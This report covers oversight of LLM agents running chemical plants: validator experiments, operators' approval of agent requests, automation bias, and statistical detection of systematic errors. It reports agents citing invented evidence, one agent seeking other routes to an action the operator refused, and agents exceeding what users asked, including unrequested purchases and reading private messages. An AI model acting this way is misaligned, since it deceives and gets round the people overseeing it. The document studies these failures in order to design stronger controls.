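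Misra and colleagues separate the diagnosis from the action because a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad action. An agent might recognise that a reactor has lost cooling and then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow meter. An agent that hasn't found the cause may still act properly by holding, asking for a measurement or escalating, all of which count as valid actions. In one distillation case, escalation is the only acceptable answer because the agent has no authority to intervene.

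The white paper *ADMITBench* proposes a way to test agents but reports no results from any model. Its two plant descriptions, a reactor and a distillation column, come from the same project. The software applies its rules consistently, but people wrote those rules, and a mistake in them would produce consistently wrong verdicts.

### The OperAItor experiments

*OperAItor*, published in November 2026, compares all these validators on one simulated plant. The plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then separates the acetone in a distillation column, at about four tonnes an hour. It has eight conventional controllers, 22 alarms and five pumps, each with a standby. Eleven protective interlocks serve as the safety instrumented system, and six of them stop the plant.

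The interlocks work from the true state of the process, not from the readings the controllers use. In one of the faults, the pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low on a reactor that should run at 3.0 bar. A controller using that reading would raise the true pressure toward 4.2 bar, but the first pressure interlock acts when the true pressure reaches 4.0 bar.

When the monitor detects a fault, the software assembles a diagnosis and relevant facts about the plant, and an LLM proposes up to three commands. These can change setpoints or the feed rate, start a standby pump, request an operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. The LLM can't alter or bypass the interlocks.

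Vyas and Mercangöz wrote 20 scenarios. Ten have one fault, seven have two, and three have three. The faults include failed pumps, a stuck heater, lost condenser cooling and a leaking drum. Each fault eventually clears, so the agent's task is to keep the plant running until then. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop, and the total loss was $399,000 compared with running without faults. About 90% of that loss came from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop.

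*ADMITBench* tested five set-ups. One had no validation and sent the plant the first command that was technically executable. Another used a judge, which was a second call to the same model that had proposed the action. A third used a digital twin to simulate the next 30 minutes. The fourth used fixed checks, which were the first four *ADMITBench* gates. The last used those four gates and the fifth, which also simulates 30 minutes.

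The fifth gate rejects an action that would cross a protective limit or use up too much of the safety margin, which is 1 at the normal operating point and 0 at the limit. For column pressure, the normal value is 1.0 bar and the limit is 1.35 bar, so a pressure of 1.14 bar leaves a margin of 0.6. Suppose the pressure would reach 1.14 bar with no action and 1.24 bar with the proposed action, which would leave a margin of 0.31. If pressure is the variable closest to its limit, the gate rejects the action because the margin would be more than 0.2 lower than with no action.

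The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios and, in brackets, the money saved compared with using no agent. In the "repeated" column, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other columns, the models made a new decision only when something important changed, such as another pump failing.

| Validation | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
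|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 ($179,000) | 7 ($233,000) | 7 ($235,000) | 7 ($235,000) | 13 ($109,000) |
| Model judge | 11 ($135,000) | 6 ($245,000) | 7 ($235,000) | 7 ($235,000) | 15 ($70,000) |
| Digital twin | 5 ($260,000) | 7 ($232,000) | 7 ($234,000) | 7 ($234,000) | 12 ($131,000) |
| Fixed checks | 5 ($259,000) | 5 ($265,000) | 8 ($209,000) | 7 ($235,000) | 7 ($235,000) |
| Fixed checks and simulation | 6 ($237,000) | 7 ($237,000) | 7 ($238,000) | 7 ($238,000) | 9 ($197,000) |

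With validation, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 and Mistral cut the number of stops from 18 to between five and eight. Most of the improvement came from having an agent rather than from the validators, since the same three models had only seven stops without validators when they made event-driven decisions. In the simplest scenarios, the agent only had to start the standby pump.

In each of seven scenarios, most of the set-ups failed, which probably explains why the number seven recurs in the table. Four of the seven involved lost condenser cooling. For those four, Vyas and Mercangöz searched a list of permitted actions and found no single action that would have kept the plant within its limits. The right response in those cases may be to escalate or to shut down in an orderly way, but the main score gives no credit for either.

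The validators made more difference when GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly. When a drum leaked, the unvalidated agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drew out even more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes without an agent. With the digital twin as validator, the agent lowered the feed rate and raised the temperature target at the top of the column, and the plant kept running until the leak ended. With a failing hydrogen vent, both the unvalidated agent and the one with a judge made so many adjustments that the plant stopped after the fault had cleared. The checks may have helped more here because an agent that acts often has more chances to do harm. But the repeated runs also used a different method of diagnosis, so the difference between the two sets of GPT-5 nano results can't be attributed to repeated action alone.

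Llama, the smallest model, had 13 stops without validation, 15 with the judge and seven with the fixed checks. This looks like the strongest evidence for fixed checks, but blocking bad actions can't explain all of the reduction. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without validation, and rejecting a proposal can't start a pump. With the fixed checks, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Filling in the required record, or getting specific feedback after a rejection, may have helped the model produce a usable command. The set-ups with fixed checks also had an LLM plan the response, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

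Every figure in the table comes from a single run of each scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. Most of the differences among the three larger models are that small.

### Small models and a perfect twin

All four models were small and much weaker than the best available when *OperAItor* came out. A weak agent makes more mistakes for a validator to catch, so Llama probably gained more from fixed checks than a strong model would. A strong agent might also succeed in scenarios where all four models failed. The judge was as weak as the agent it judged, so its poor results don't show that a much stronger judge would fail too.

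There is little evidence on whether a larger model would have chosen better actions. Vyas and Mercangöz reran six of the failed scenarios with GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini, and gave both models more information about the plant. Neither the extra information nor the larger model consistently improved the results. In several runs, both models kept proposing more reflux, the liquid pumped from the drum back into the column, while the drum was running empty.

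The twin had the opposite problem, since it was better than any real one. It was an exact copy of the simulated plant, with the same equations, hidden state and active faults. When the pressure sensor read 1.2 bar low, the twin still started from the true pressure. A real twin has to estimate the plant's state from its sensors, so it might start from the false pressure and approve an action that the true pressure makes dangerous. The figures for the twin, and for the fixed checks with simulation, are therefore probably better than a plant could expect. Even so, when the three larger models made event-driven decisions, none of them had fewer stops with the perfect twin than with no validation. A better simulation doesn't help if the agent never proposes the action that would save the plant, or if no such action exists.

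The simulation was also paused while the agent and validator worked. GPT-5 nano took an average of 8 seconds per decision without validation, 20 with the judge, 28 with the fixed checks and 118 with the twin. Mistral with the twin averaged 405 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. If the reflux pump fails and nobody intervenes, the plant stops about seven minutes after the fault. In a separate test, the monitor took two minutes to confirm the fault, which would leave about five for a decision, so Mistral's average decision would have come too late in a running plant. Faster computers would shorten the delay, but an engineer choosing a validator should compare its slowest decisions with the time the process allows.

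### When every proposal fails

A validator that rejected every action would never approve a harmful one, but the plant would then be running without an agent. In *OperAItor*, that would bring back the 18 stops, so each rejection needs a next step.

The agent in *OperAItor* gets feedback after a rejection and can make up to four proposals per decision. If all four fail the fixed checks or the judge rejects them, the software sends no new command and leaves the conventional controllers in charge. The digital twin, by contrast, first looks for a proposal that would fully restore the plant. If it finds none, it sends the best proposal, provided that would be better than doing nothing. This fallback matters because the first proposal passed the full-restoration test in only 3% of decisions in the repeated runs.

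The fixed checks often rejected proposals because the record left out a step of the procedure or cited evidence that didn't exist, even if the command itself might have helped. The number of rejections therefore doesn't show how dangerous the agent is. When Vyas and Mercangöz tested the checks with deliberately improper proposals, the checks blocked them in only 12 of 20 cases.

In an earlier experiment, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (*From Detection to Action*, 2026) tested fault-recovery agents from Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg on simulations of a set of mixing tanks and a chemical reactor. They ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models. GPT-4.1-mini recovered from every fault in the mixing tanks without needing a correction. GPT-4o-mini sometimes needed several attempts, and for some faults, retrying with feedback corrected all its mistakes.

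For other faults the feedback did little. The table shows the three in which GPT-4o-mini did worst.

| Fault | Successful runs | Share of runs needing correction that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded pump, mixing tanks | 5 of 10 | 44% |
| Faulty sensor, mixing tanks | 6 of 10 | 33% |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed, reactor | 4 of 10 | 0% |

Vyas and colleagues attribute the difference to systematic errors. With the degraded pump, the model always included the equipment it needed but kept switching on extra equipment, including the failing pump. With the stuck cooling valve, it kept proposing setpoints from which the reactor couldn't recover. GPT-4.1-mini solved the same problem in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections. Repeated attempts can correct an occasional mistake but are much less likely to correct a misunderstanding of the fault.

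The number of retries should therefore depend on why the proposals fail. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting how often the agent may fail in the same way, and telling it which limit it would breach and by how much. For instance, if three proposals in a row would overfill the same tank, a fourth is unlikely to help. The software should then hand control to the engineered fallback and send the operator the rejected proposals, with the reasons, to help them solve the fault.

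A retry also uses time the operator may need. If the agent spends six of the escalation ladder's 30 minutes on failed proposals, people have only 24 left. The deadline should run from the alarm, not from when the agent stops retrying.

### Why the agent's own report is not evidence

An agent requesting approval to stop the compressor might report that it has compared the bearing temperature with a second sensor. The statement may be true, or the model may have generated it only because the form required an answer. A validator that accepts the statement has checked only that the agent filled in the form.

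*OperAItor*'s fixed checks deal with this by keeping a separate record of evidence, which ordinary software fills directly from the measurements, alarms, interlocks and pump states. When the agent cites an entry, the software checks whether it exists and supports the action. A diagnosis written by an LLM counts as a hypothesis and can't serve as the required evidence. Misra and colleagues state the general rule that trust in a piece of evidence should depend on where it came from, not on how the model describes it.

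This protects against invented evidence but not against false readings. If the misplaced temperature sensor reads 76°C, the record will contain 76°C. Finding that error still requires the second sensor or the physical balance.

The agent's report of its actions needs checking too. In *OperAItor*, the software separates the command the agent requests from the action the equipment delivers. When the hydrogen vent fails, it can open to only 20%, even if the agent and an interlock both order it to open fully. A log of commands would show an open vent while the pressure kept rising. For the compressor, the software should confirm a stop from the motor current and the falling air flow, not from the agent's message that it sent the command.

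The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues recommends comparing the twin's predicted course with the actual one while a slow action is under way. If the twin predicted that the pressure would fall by 0.3 bar in ten minutes and it has risen instead, the model, a sensor or the equipment is at fault. A mismatch should stop any further steps and bring in the operator before the process reaches a limit.

CISA advises plant owners to log an AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from that of any person or ordinary machine. Otherwise, an investigator might not be able to tell whether the agent or an operator changed a setpoint. The sensor readings in the log should come straight from the sensors, because an operator who sees only the agent's summary cannot independently check it.

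## How well do operators catch the agent's mistakes?

Many of the plant's safeguards rely on a person to approve an action, answer a question or notice a problem. The earlier calculations assumed that this person is right 70% or 90% of the time. If the operator approved every stop the agent proposed, asking about the 59 alarms in the example would cost $118,000 and prevent nothing, whereas a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would save about $3 million. The evidence on how well people check automated decisions comes from shops, hospitals, laboratory tasks and software teams, not from operators supervising an agent in a plant.

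### When people override an algorithm

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override its stock software. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but they increased profits on parts whose sales were still growing and reduced them on mature and declining parts. The software had little sales history for the newer parts, so the merchants probably had information that was missing from its data. For parts that had sold steadily for years, the software already had most of the relevant information.

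A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants could correct the demand forecast before the algorithm used it. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with automation alone.

The experiment covered 17,476 items and 24 merchants. In the web appendix, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele divide the items into ten equal groups by gross margin. The two groups with the highest margins account for 97% of the total gain from the merchants' changes, while in three of the lower groups the changes lost money. The merchants changed the forecast for about four in five established products, whether the margin was high or low, so they didn't concentrate on the items where they could help most.

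The appendix also gives a condition for when a correction helps. Let ε be the algorithm's forecast error and η the merchant's change. The variance of the corrected forecast's error is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The change adds its own variance, var(η), so it reduces the total variance only if it offsets enough of the algorithm's error, that is, if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). For example, if the algorithm predicts sales of 100 and the true figure is 110, a merchant who adds 15 improves the forecast, but one who adds 30 makes it worse, even though both were right to raise it. At the retailer, var(η) + 2cov(ε, η) was 2,361 − 2 × 2,065, or about −1,768, so the merchants removed more noise than they added.

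Correcting the agent's inputs instead of overriding its decisions is a sensible default for a plant, although the two experiments don't prove it is better, because neither compared the two directly. An operator who knows that line 2 will be down on Thursday should enter that fact and let the agent reschedule, instead of moving the jobs by hand. The agent can then account for the shutdown in its other decisions.

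The best-known study of people changing the order of their work, *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez and colleagues, 2018), analysed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists who could depart from the order of their queues. They often picked out similar cases or quick ones. Because cases were assigned to the queues at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of the reordering itself, and they found that it made the doctors less productive. Pearson, in *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*, reports a 13% increase in reading time and a loss of 2,494 hours a year. Doctors worked faster when similar cases happened to arrive together, but when they found and grouped such cases themselves, the search took more time than the grouping saved. Experienced doctors reordered more often, but their productivity suffered less.

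*What's in a Queue?* (Kagan, 2026) tested a similar choice in an online task where people filled grocery orders, with about 100 people in each version. People who did the easy orders first made more errors. But the link disappeared when Kagan compared each person's work only with their own other work, so the people who preferred easy orders were probably more careless. When Kagan required everyone to start with the easy orders, the error rate fell by about 30%, but the fixed order also slowed down the most capable workers. This doesn't contradict the radiology result, which was about speed. It does mean that a plant should judge overrides by comparing each operator's own shifts, rather than comparing operators who override often with those who seldom do.

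People also override algorithms for reasons that have little to do with whether the algorithm is right. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who decided what a retailer's shops should stock. When they overrode the model for company-owned shops, they reduced the stock 7% of the time. For independent shops, whose owners often wanted less stock, they did so 37% of the time, and those decisions turned out worse. In Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads*, doctors who could choose their cases got to the better-paid, less urgent ones sooner.

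In a field experiment on loan applications, people and an algorithm did better together than either did alone. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* (2026) reports that people added the most value when they noticed the algorithm contradicting itself and overrode it for that reason. A plant operator might similarly notice that the agent has predicted that a bearing will fail tonight but has scheduled the compressor to run at full load.

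The same overview describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people tended to take a fixed average of their own estimate and the algorithm's. They therefore deferred too much when they had information the algorithm lacked, and too little when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. If the compressor agent's request lists vibration, temperature and the order book, an operator who smells hot oil can see that the agent hasn't taken the smell into account.

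### When the agent says nothing

If the agent doesn't notice a failing bearing, it sends no request, so the operator has no decision to override. The operator may also take the lack of a request as proof that all is well. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of one's own checks.

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues. People with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, while people without one missed 3%. For those who had the aid, it had in effect replaced their own monitoring. The post also cites Norman Mackworth's experiments from around 1950, in which people watching for rare signals became much worse at spotting them within half an hour. An operator who has to watch a reliable agent for a whole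 shift has both problems, reliance on the automation and declining attention.

### Why most warnings are false

Suppose the compressor develops a fault in 1% of weeks. The agent detects 95% of faults, and it warns falsely in 5% of healthy weeks. Over 10,000 weeks, the results would be:

| | Weeks with a fault | Healthy weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent warns | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Agent doesn't warn | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
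| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 warnings, or about 16%, are real, even though the agent is right 95% of the time both when there is a fault and when there isn't. Healthy weeks are 99 times as common as weeks with a fault, so the 5% error rate in healthy weeks produces most of the warnings.

An operator with one compressor gets about three warnings a year, and a real one about every two years. There is a 17% chance that the first ten warnings are all false, so some operators will go more than three years without seeing a real one. A 16% chance of a $600,000 failure easily justifies a $2,000 inspection, even though an operator who dismissed every warning would be right five times out of six.

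The absence of a warning is much more reliable than a warning. When the agent gives no warning, the chance of a fault is 5 in 9,410, or about 1 in 1,900. Operators therefore learn from experience to take warnings lightly and to trust silence completely. These habits are understandable, but they are harmful when one of the rare faults occurs.

False alarms and misses call for different responses. After several false alarms, an operator may answer more slowly or inspect less carefully. After the agent misses a fault, the operator may go back to watching the raw readings, which is safer but uses the time the agent was meant to save. Lowering the agent's alarm threshold to avoid another miss brings more false alarms.

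The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, is an extreme example of the harm frequent false stops can do. According to the same blog post, its software paused treatment for minor faults so often that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. They kept pressing it when the software really was malfunctioning, and six patients received massive overdoses. People also ignore warnings that are in their own interest. In a field experiment in the special issue, a banking app warned customers that they were about to overdraw their accounts. Many did nothing, although more responded when the messages were simpler.

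Reducing false warnings is the best way to make the compressor warnings more believable. If the agent detected every fault but still warned falsely in 5% of healthy weeks, the share of warnings that were real would rise only from 16% to 17%. If it detected 95% of faults, as it does now, but warned falsely in only 1% of healthy weeks, the share would rise to 49%. Following each of the current warnings with a second, equally accurate test would raise the share from 16% to 78% if the two tests failed independently. But the second test would also reject some real warnings, so the plant would miss about ten faults in 100 instead of five.

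### How often people approve an agent's requests

Software developers have the most experience of approving AI agents' actions, because coding agents often ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people were checking the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

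Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a separate AI model that reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers also rarely caught dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They refused only six of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the classifier blocked (15%). Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The earlier calculation for the compressor assumed that the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the agent's, and results like these suggest that this assumption is optimistic.

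Plant operators would probably do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, which replaces most requests with the classifier. Even so, the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Approval rates also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. These approval rates are much lower than Anthropic's because reviewers often comment on code without approving or rejecting it.

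The reviewers who became more approving also tended to write fewer comments, which suggests that at least some of them were checking less. The agents' code may have improved during those months, which would justify more approvals, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. The size of the proposed changes stayed about the same, though, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

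People without a software background have similar difficulties. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time.

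Another group first set standing rules for four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. Yan had added extra people to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. All the groups reported a high sense of control, so a plant can't rely on operators' impressions to find out whether their checks work.

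Anthropic's measurements of its agents in use suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). These users may be moving from checking each action to watching for problems. A plant that tracks only how often operators approve actions would miss this change, so it should also count how often they intervene unprompted.

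### An independent reading

People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to research on anchoring cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). To counter this, the screen could first show the compressor's vibration trend without the agent's estimate, and the operator would enter "sound" or "failing" before seeing the rest.

An operator's answer is much more informative when the operator judges independently of the agent. In the base-rate example, a warning has a 16% chance of being real. Suppose an operator who judges independently is right 90% of the time. If the operator also judges the bearing to be failing, the chance rises to 63%, and if the operator judges it sound, the chance falls to 2%. If the operator just repeats the agent's conclusion, the chance stays at 16%.

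The agent's sensor may be wrong, so the operator should take a separate reading where possible, for example with a handheld thermometer. This takes time, and the escalation ladder allows the operator only five minutes. A plant could require the separate reading for slower decisions, such as whether to replace a bearing next week, and for a random sample of urgent ones.

### Reasons and refusals

A plant can also require a reason for each override, though the case for this is indirect. In the field studies, overrides tended to help when people had specific information about, for example, a new product or a contradiction in the algorithm's output, and requiring a reason prompts the operator to state that information. The screen could offer a short list, such as "sensor looks wrong", "work the agent doesn't know about" and "something seems off, not sure what". The last option is important because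 an experienced operator may notice a strange noise before they can explain it. The answers can later help engineers find recurring faults.

If operators have to give a reason only when they override the agent, approving becomes the easier choice. The software should therefore also ask for one piece of evidence with each approval, such as the reading the operator checked. Operators should always be able to stop the agent or the machine immediately and give the reason afterwards.

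Approval requests also need to describe what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. An operator who sees "set PV-104 to 0" may approve it without realising that it will stop both packing lines.

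A refusal should cover an action's effect as well as the action itself. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several of an agent's requests. The agent kept trying other approaches, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If an operator refuses to let an agent stop the compressor, the agent shouldn't be able to idle the packing lines by lowering the air pressure instead. The software should block every action with the same effect until the operator lifts the refusal.

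### Planted tests and fewer requests

Anthropic's experiment suggests a way for a plant to measure how well its operators catch the agent's mistakes. The software could occasionally show a proposal to stop a healthy compressor and record whether the operator refuses it. As in Anthropic's test, only the text of the request would be false, and approving it would have no effect on the machine. The software should tell the operator right afterwards that it was a test. To test for missed faults, the plant could replay old recordings on a training screen. False readings on a live display would be dangerous because somebody might act on them.

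A few tests give only a rough estimate of one operator's catch rate. An operator who catches nine out of ten mistakes could have a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. If ten operators catch 90 out of 100 between them, the range for the group narrows to about 82–95%. The results are more useful for judging the screen design or a whole crew than for ranking individuals. Anthropic's experiment measured attention without trying to improve it, so it doesn't show whether regular tests would make people more careful.

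Sending fewer requests might help more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests, and whose chance of catching a dangerous action then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the software sent every action for review, and 42% got through when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue, not from measurements of real people.

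Studies of people give mixed evidence on whether fewer requests help them catch mistakes. Anthropic's testers got worse as requests accumulated. In Yan's experiment, however, people with standing rules saw an average of 11 requests instead of 18 and still approved more of the excessive actions. The session took about 11 minutes, which was probably too short for fatigue to matter much. Fewer requests may therefore help operators stay attentive over a long shift without making them more careful at the start.

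A sensible limit for the plant would count everything that interrupts the operator, including ordinary alarms. Once a shift reaches the limit, further requests could go to a second person. The software could also combine related requests into one plan. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different, so the higher rate doesn't prove they caught more errors, but they were at least considering what they were asked to approve.

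### Protection from blame

An operator who rejects a stop may be responsible for a $600,000 breakdown. If the same operator approves a false stop, the plant loses $80,000, but the decision looks like the agent's. Agreeing with the agent is therefore safer for the operator, even when the operator thinks it is wrong. An output bonus has the opposite effect, encouraging operators to reject stops that the machine needs. In a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms, Ben Green warned that such oversight can shift the blame to whoever clicked "confirm" (cited in the blog post on rubber-stamping).

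The retail and radiology studies indirectly support changing these incentives, because people in those studies made choices in line with their pay or the wishes of the shop owners they dealt with. A plant could promise in writing that nobody will be disciplined for stopping the agent or the compressor in good faith. It should also charge the cost of such a stop to the plant as a whole, so that the stop doesn't reduce the shift's bonus.

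Supervisors should judge a decision by what the operator knew at the time. If the operator has nobody else to ask, stopping the compressor is the right choice at a 16% chance of a fault, because the break-even point is 13%. An operator who stops it at that probability will shut down a healthy machine about five times out of six. If supervisors count those stops as mistakes, they teach operators to ignore such warnings, including the ones that are real.

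## How are systematic errors detected and corrected?

An operator who rejects a false stop saves the plant $80,000 but doesn't correct whatever caused the agent to order it. If the cause is a badly fitted sensor, the agent will order another stop on the next warm afternoon, and a less attentive operator may approve it. Somebody has to recognize that these mistakes share a cause, find it and correct it. The evidence on how to do this comes from prediction models tested on factory records, from simulations and from medicine, not from agents running plants. The compressor figures, including the $80,000, are invented.

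### Common cause or bad luck?

Suppose the agent now stops the compressor on its own only when it is fairly sure, and 10% of these stops normally turn out to be unnecessary. If five of the next 12 are unnecessary, an engineer should look for a cause, because at the usual 10% rate, five or more would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

A simpler rule, which requires no calculation, is to investigate after three wrong stops in a row. But even if the error rate stays at 10%, this rule has about a 16% chance of triggering at least once in 200 stops. It can also miss a real problem for a long time, because a single correct stop resets the count.

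A cumulative-sum chart, which quality engineers have used since the 1950s, keeps a running score so that earlier errors can still count. In a simple version, the score starts at zero, rises by 4 points for each wrong stop and falls by 1 for each correct stop, but never drops below zero. The score tends to drift back to zero when the error rate is under 20% and to climb when it is above 20%. The chart signals when the score reaches a set limit. With a limit of 10, the sequence wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong gives scores of 4, 3, 2, 6 and 10, so the chart signals at the fifth stop.

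| Rule | Average stops before a false signal (error rate still 10%) | Average stops before a true signal (error rate now 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three wrong in a row | 1,110 | 24 |
| Chart with a limit of 16 | 1,250 | 15 |
| Chart with a limit of 10 | 184 | 9 |

The chart with a limit of 16 gives slightly fewer false signals than the simple rule and takes about two-thirds as long to detect the problem. Lowering the limit to 10 speeds up detection further but produces many more false signals.

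At a 40% error rate, nearly four of the nine stops are false, and these cost the plant about $300,000. A technician with a handheld thermometer could find the misplaced sensor after the first false stop, so charts are most useful for causes that nobody has thought to check.

### Grouping the errors

A total can hide a systematic error. Suppose the agent made 60 stops in a year and nine were wrong. At a 10% error rate, nine or more wrong stops would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so the total is unremarkable. But if five of the nine were among the 12 stops made on warm afternoons, and only four were among the other 48, the errors are concentrated on warm afternoons.

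Engineers can group errors by machine, shift, product, sensor and software version. Errors concentrated on one machine suggest a badly fitted part, while errors concentrated on one product suggest that the model was trained on too little data about it. The groups often overlap. If the night shift makes all the sauce, a problem with sauce will look like a problem with the night shift until somebody compares sauce with other products made on that shift.

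Searching many groups also produces false patterns. With 20 independent groups of 12 stops each, there is about an 8% chance that at least one will contain five or more mistakes even though nothing is wrong. An engineer should therefore test a pattern found this way on the next stops before trusting it. Better still, a technician can swap the suspect sensor with one from another compressor. If the false stops move to that compressor, the sensor is at fault.

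### When the probabilities are wrong

An agent's stated probabilities can be wrong even if no single decision looks like a mistake. When it gives a 60% chance of a fault, a fault should be present about 60% of the time. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes a cumulative-sum chart that tests whether stated probabilities match outcomes in this way. The chart requires only the probabilities and the outcomes, so a plant could use it on a supplier's model without access to the model's internals.

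The chart compares each stated probability x with an adjusted one:

g(x) = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

δ multiplies the odds, and γ makes the probabilities more or less extreme. With δ = ½ and γ = 1, a stated 60% probability that a bearing is faulty becomes 43%. After each inspection, the chart adds the logarithm of the ratio between the adjusted and stated probabilities of the actual outcome. If the bearing is sound, the score rises by ln(0.57/0.40) ≈ 0.36, and if it is faulty, the score falls by about 0.34. A high score means that the adjusted probabilities fit the outcomes better than the stated ones.

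In simulations where outcomes arrived one at a time, the chart gave a false signal about every 225 to 234 outcomes and detected real errors after an average of 28 to 43. A plant that inspects one warning a week would need between six and ten months to detect such errors. The errors can also be large. Franck and colleagues fitted the same formula to an image classifier's raw confidence scores and got δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17, so a score of 99% meant a true probability of only about 66%.

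An overall measure can miss such an error. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) uses the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose 50 warnings with 60% confidence are real 30% of the time, and 200 warnings with 10% confidence are real 10% of the time. The average gap is 6 percentage points, even though confidence is 30 points too high for the warnings most likely to stop the compressor.

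### Drift tests

Outcomes can take weeks to arrive, but a drift test can give a warning sooner by comparing recent sensor readings with the model's training data. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (Zhao, Yang and Wang, 2026) did this with records from a Chinese sintering plant, which fuses fine iron ore into lumps. The laboratory results came too late to give early warning that the model was failing, but the sensor readings moved steadily away from the training data, with several sudden jumps.

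A change in the readings doesn't always matter. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) examined card-fraud records in which 190 of 428 input variables had shifted, but the model's accuracy did not consistently fall. It is more dangerous when the readings look normal but the agent's conclusions are wrong. This may happen if the plant buys bearings from a new supplier and they fail at a lower vibration than the old ones. Researchers call such a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes concept drift, and detecting it requires data on outcomes, such as records of bearing failures.

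### The outcomes nobody sees

Once the agent stops the compressor and a technician replaces the bearing, nobody can find out whether the old bearing would have failed. The plant's records are therefore most complete for the machines the agent left running. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions, where nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

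A maintenance model can be badly wrong if it ignores how machines were selected for maintenance. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) compared models on data with varying degrees of this selection. An ordinary neural network predicted outcomes accurately when machines had received preventive maintenance at random. When maintenance had gone selectively to certain machines, its predictions were bad and its decisions cost more. A method that corrected for the selection worked well in both cases.

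The most direct remedy is to inspect the bearing after every stop. If the inspection adds an hour to the stop, it costs $20,000 each time. It shows the bearing's condition but not always whether the bearing would have lasted until the next planned repair, so the technician needs a written standard for what counts as a real fault.

The plant can also limit the agent to giving advice for a while. Operators will reject some of its warnings, and the plant can then see what happens to those machines. If operators follow every warning, the plant again can't see what would have happened otherwise. In the earlier example, asking a good reviewer about every alarm was cheaper than letting the agent act alone, so an advice-only period might add no cost. It would cost more if the reviewer were inattentive or the agent had to act within seconds.

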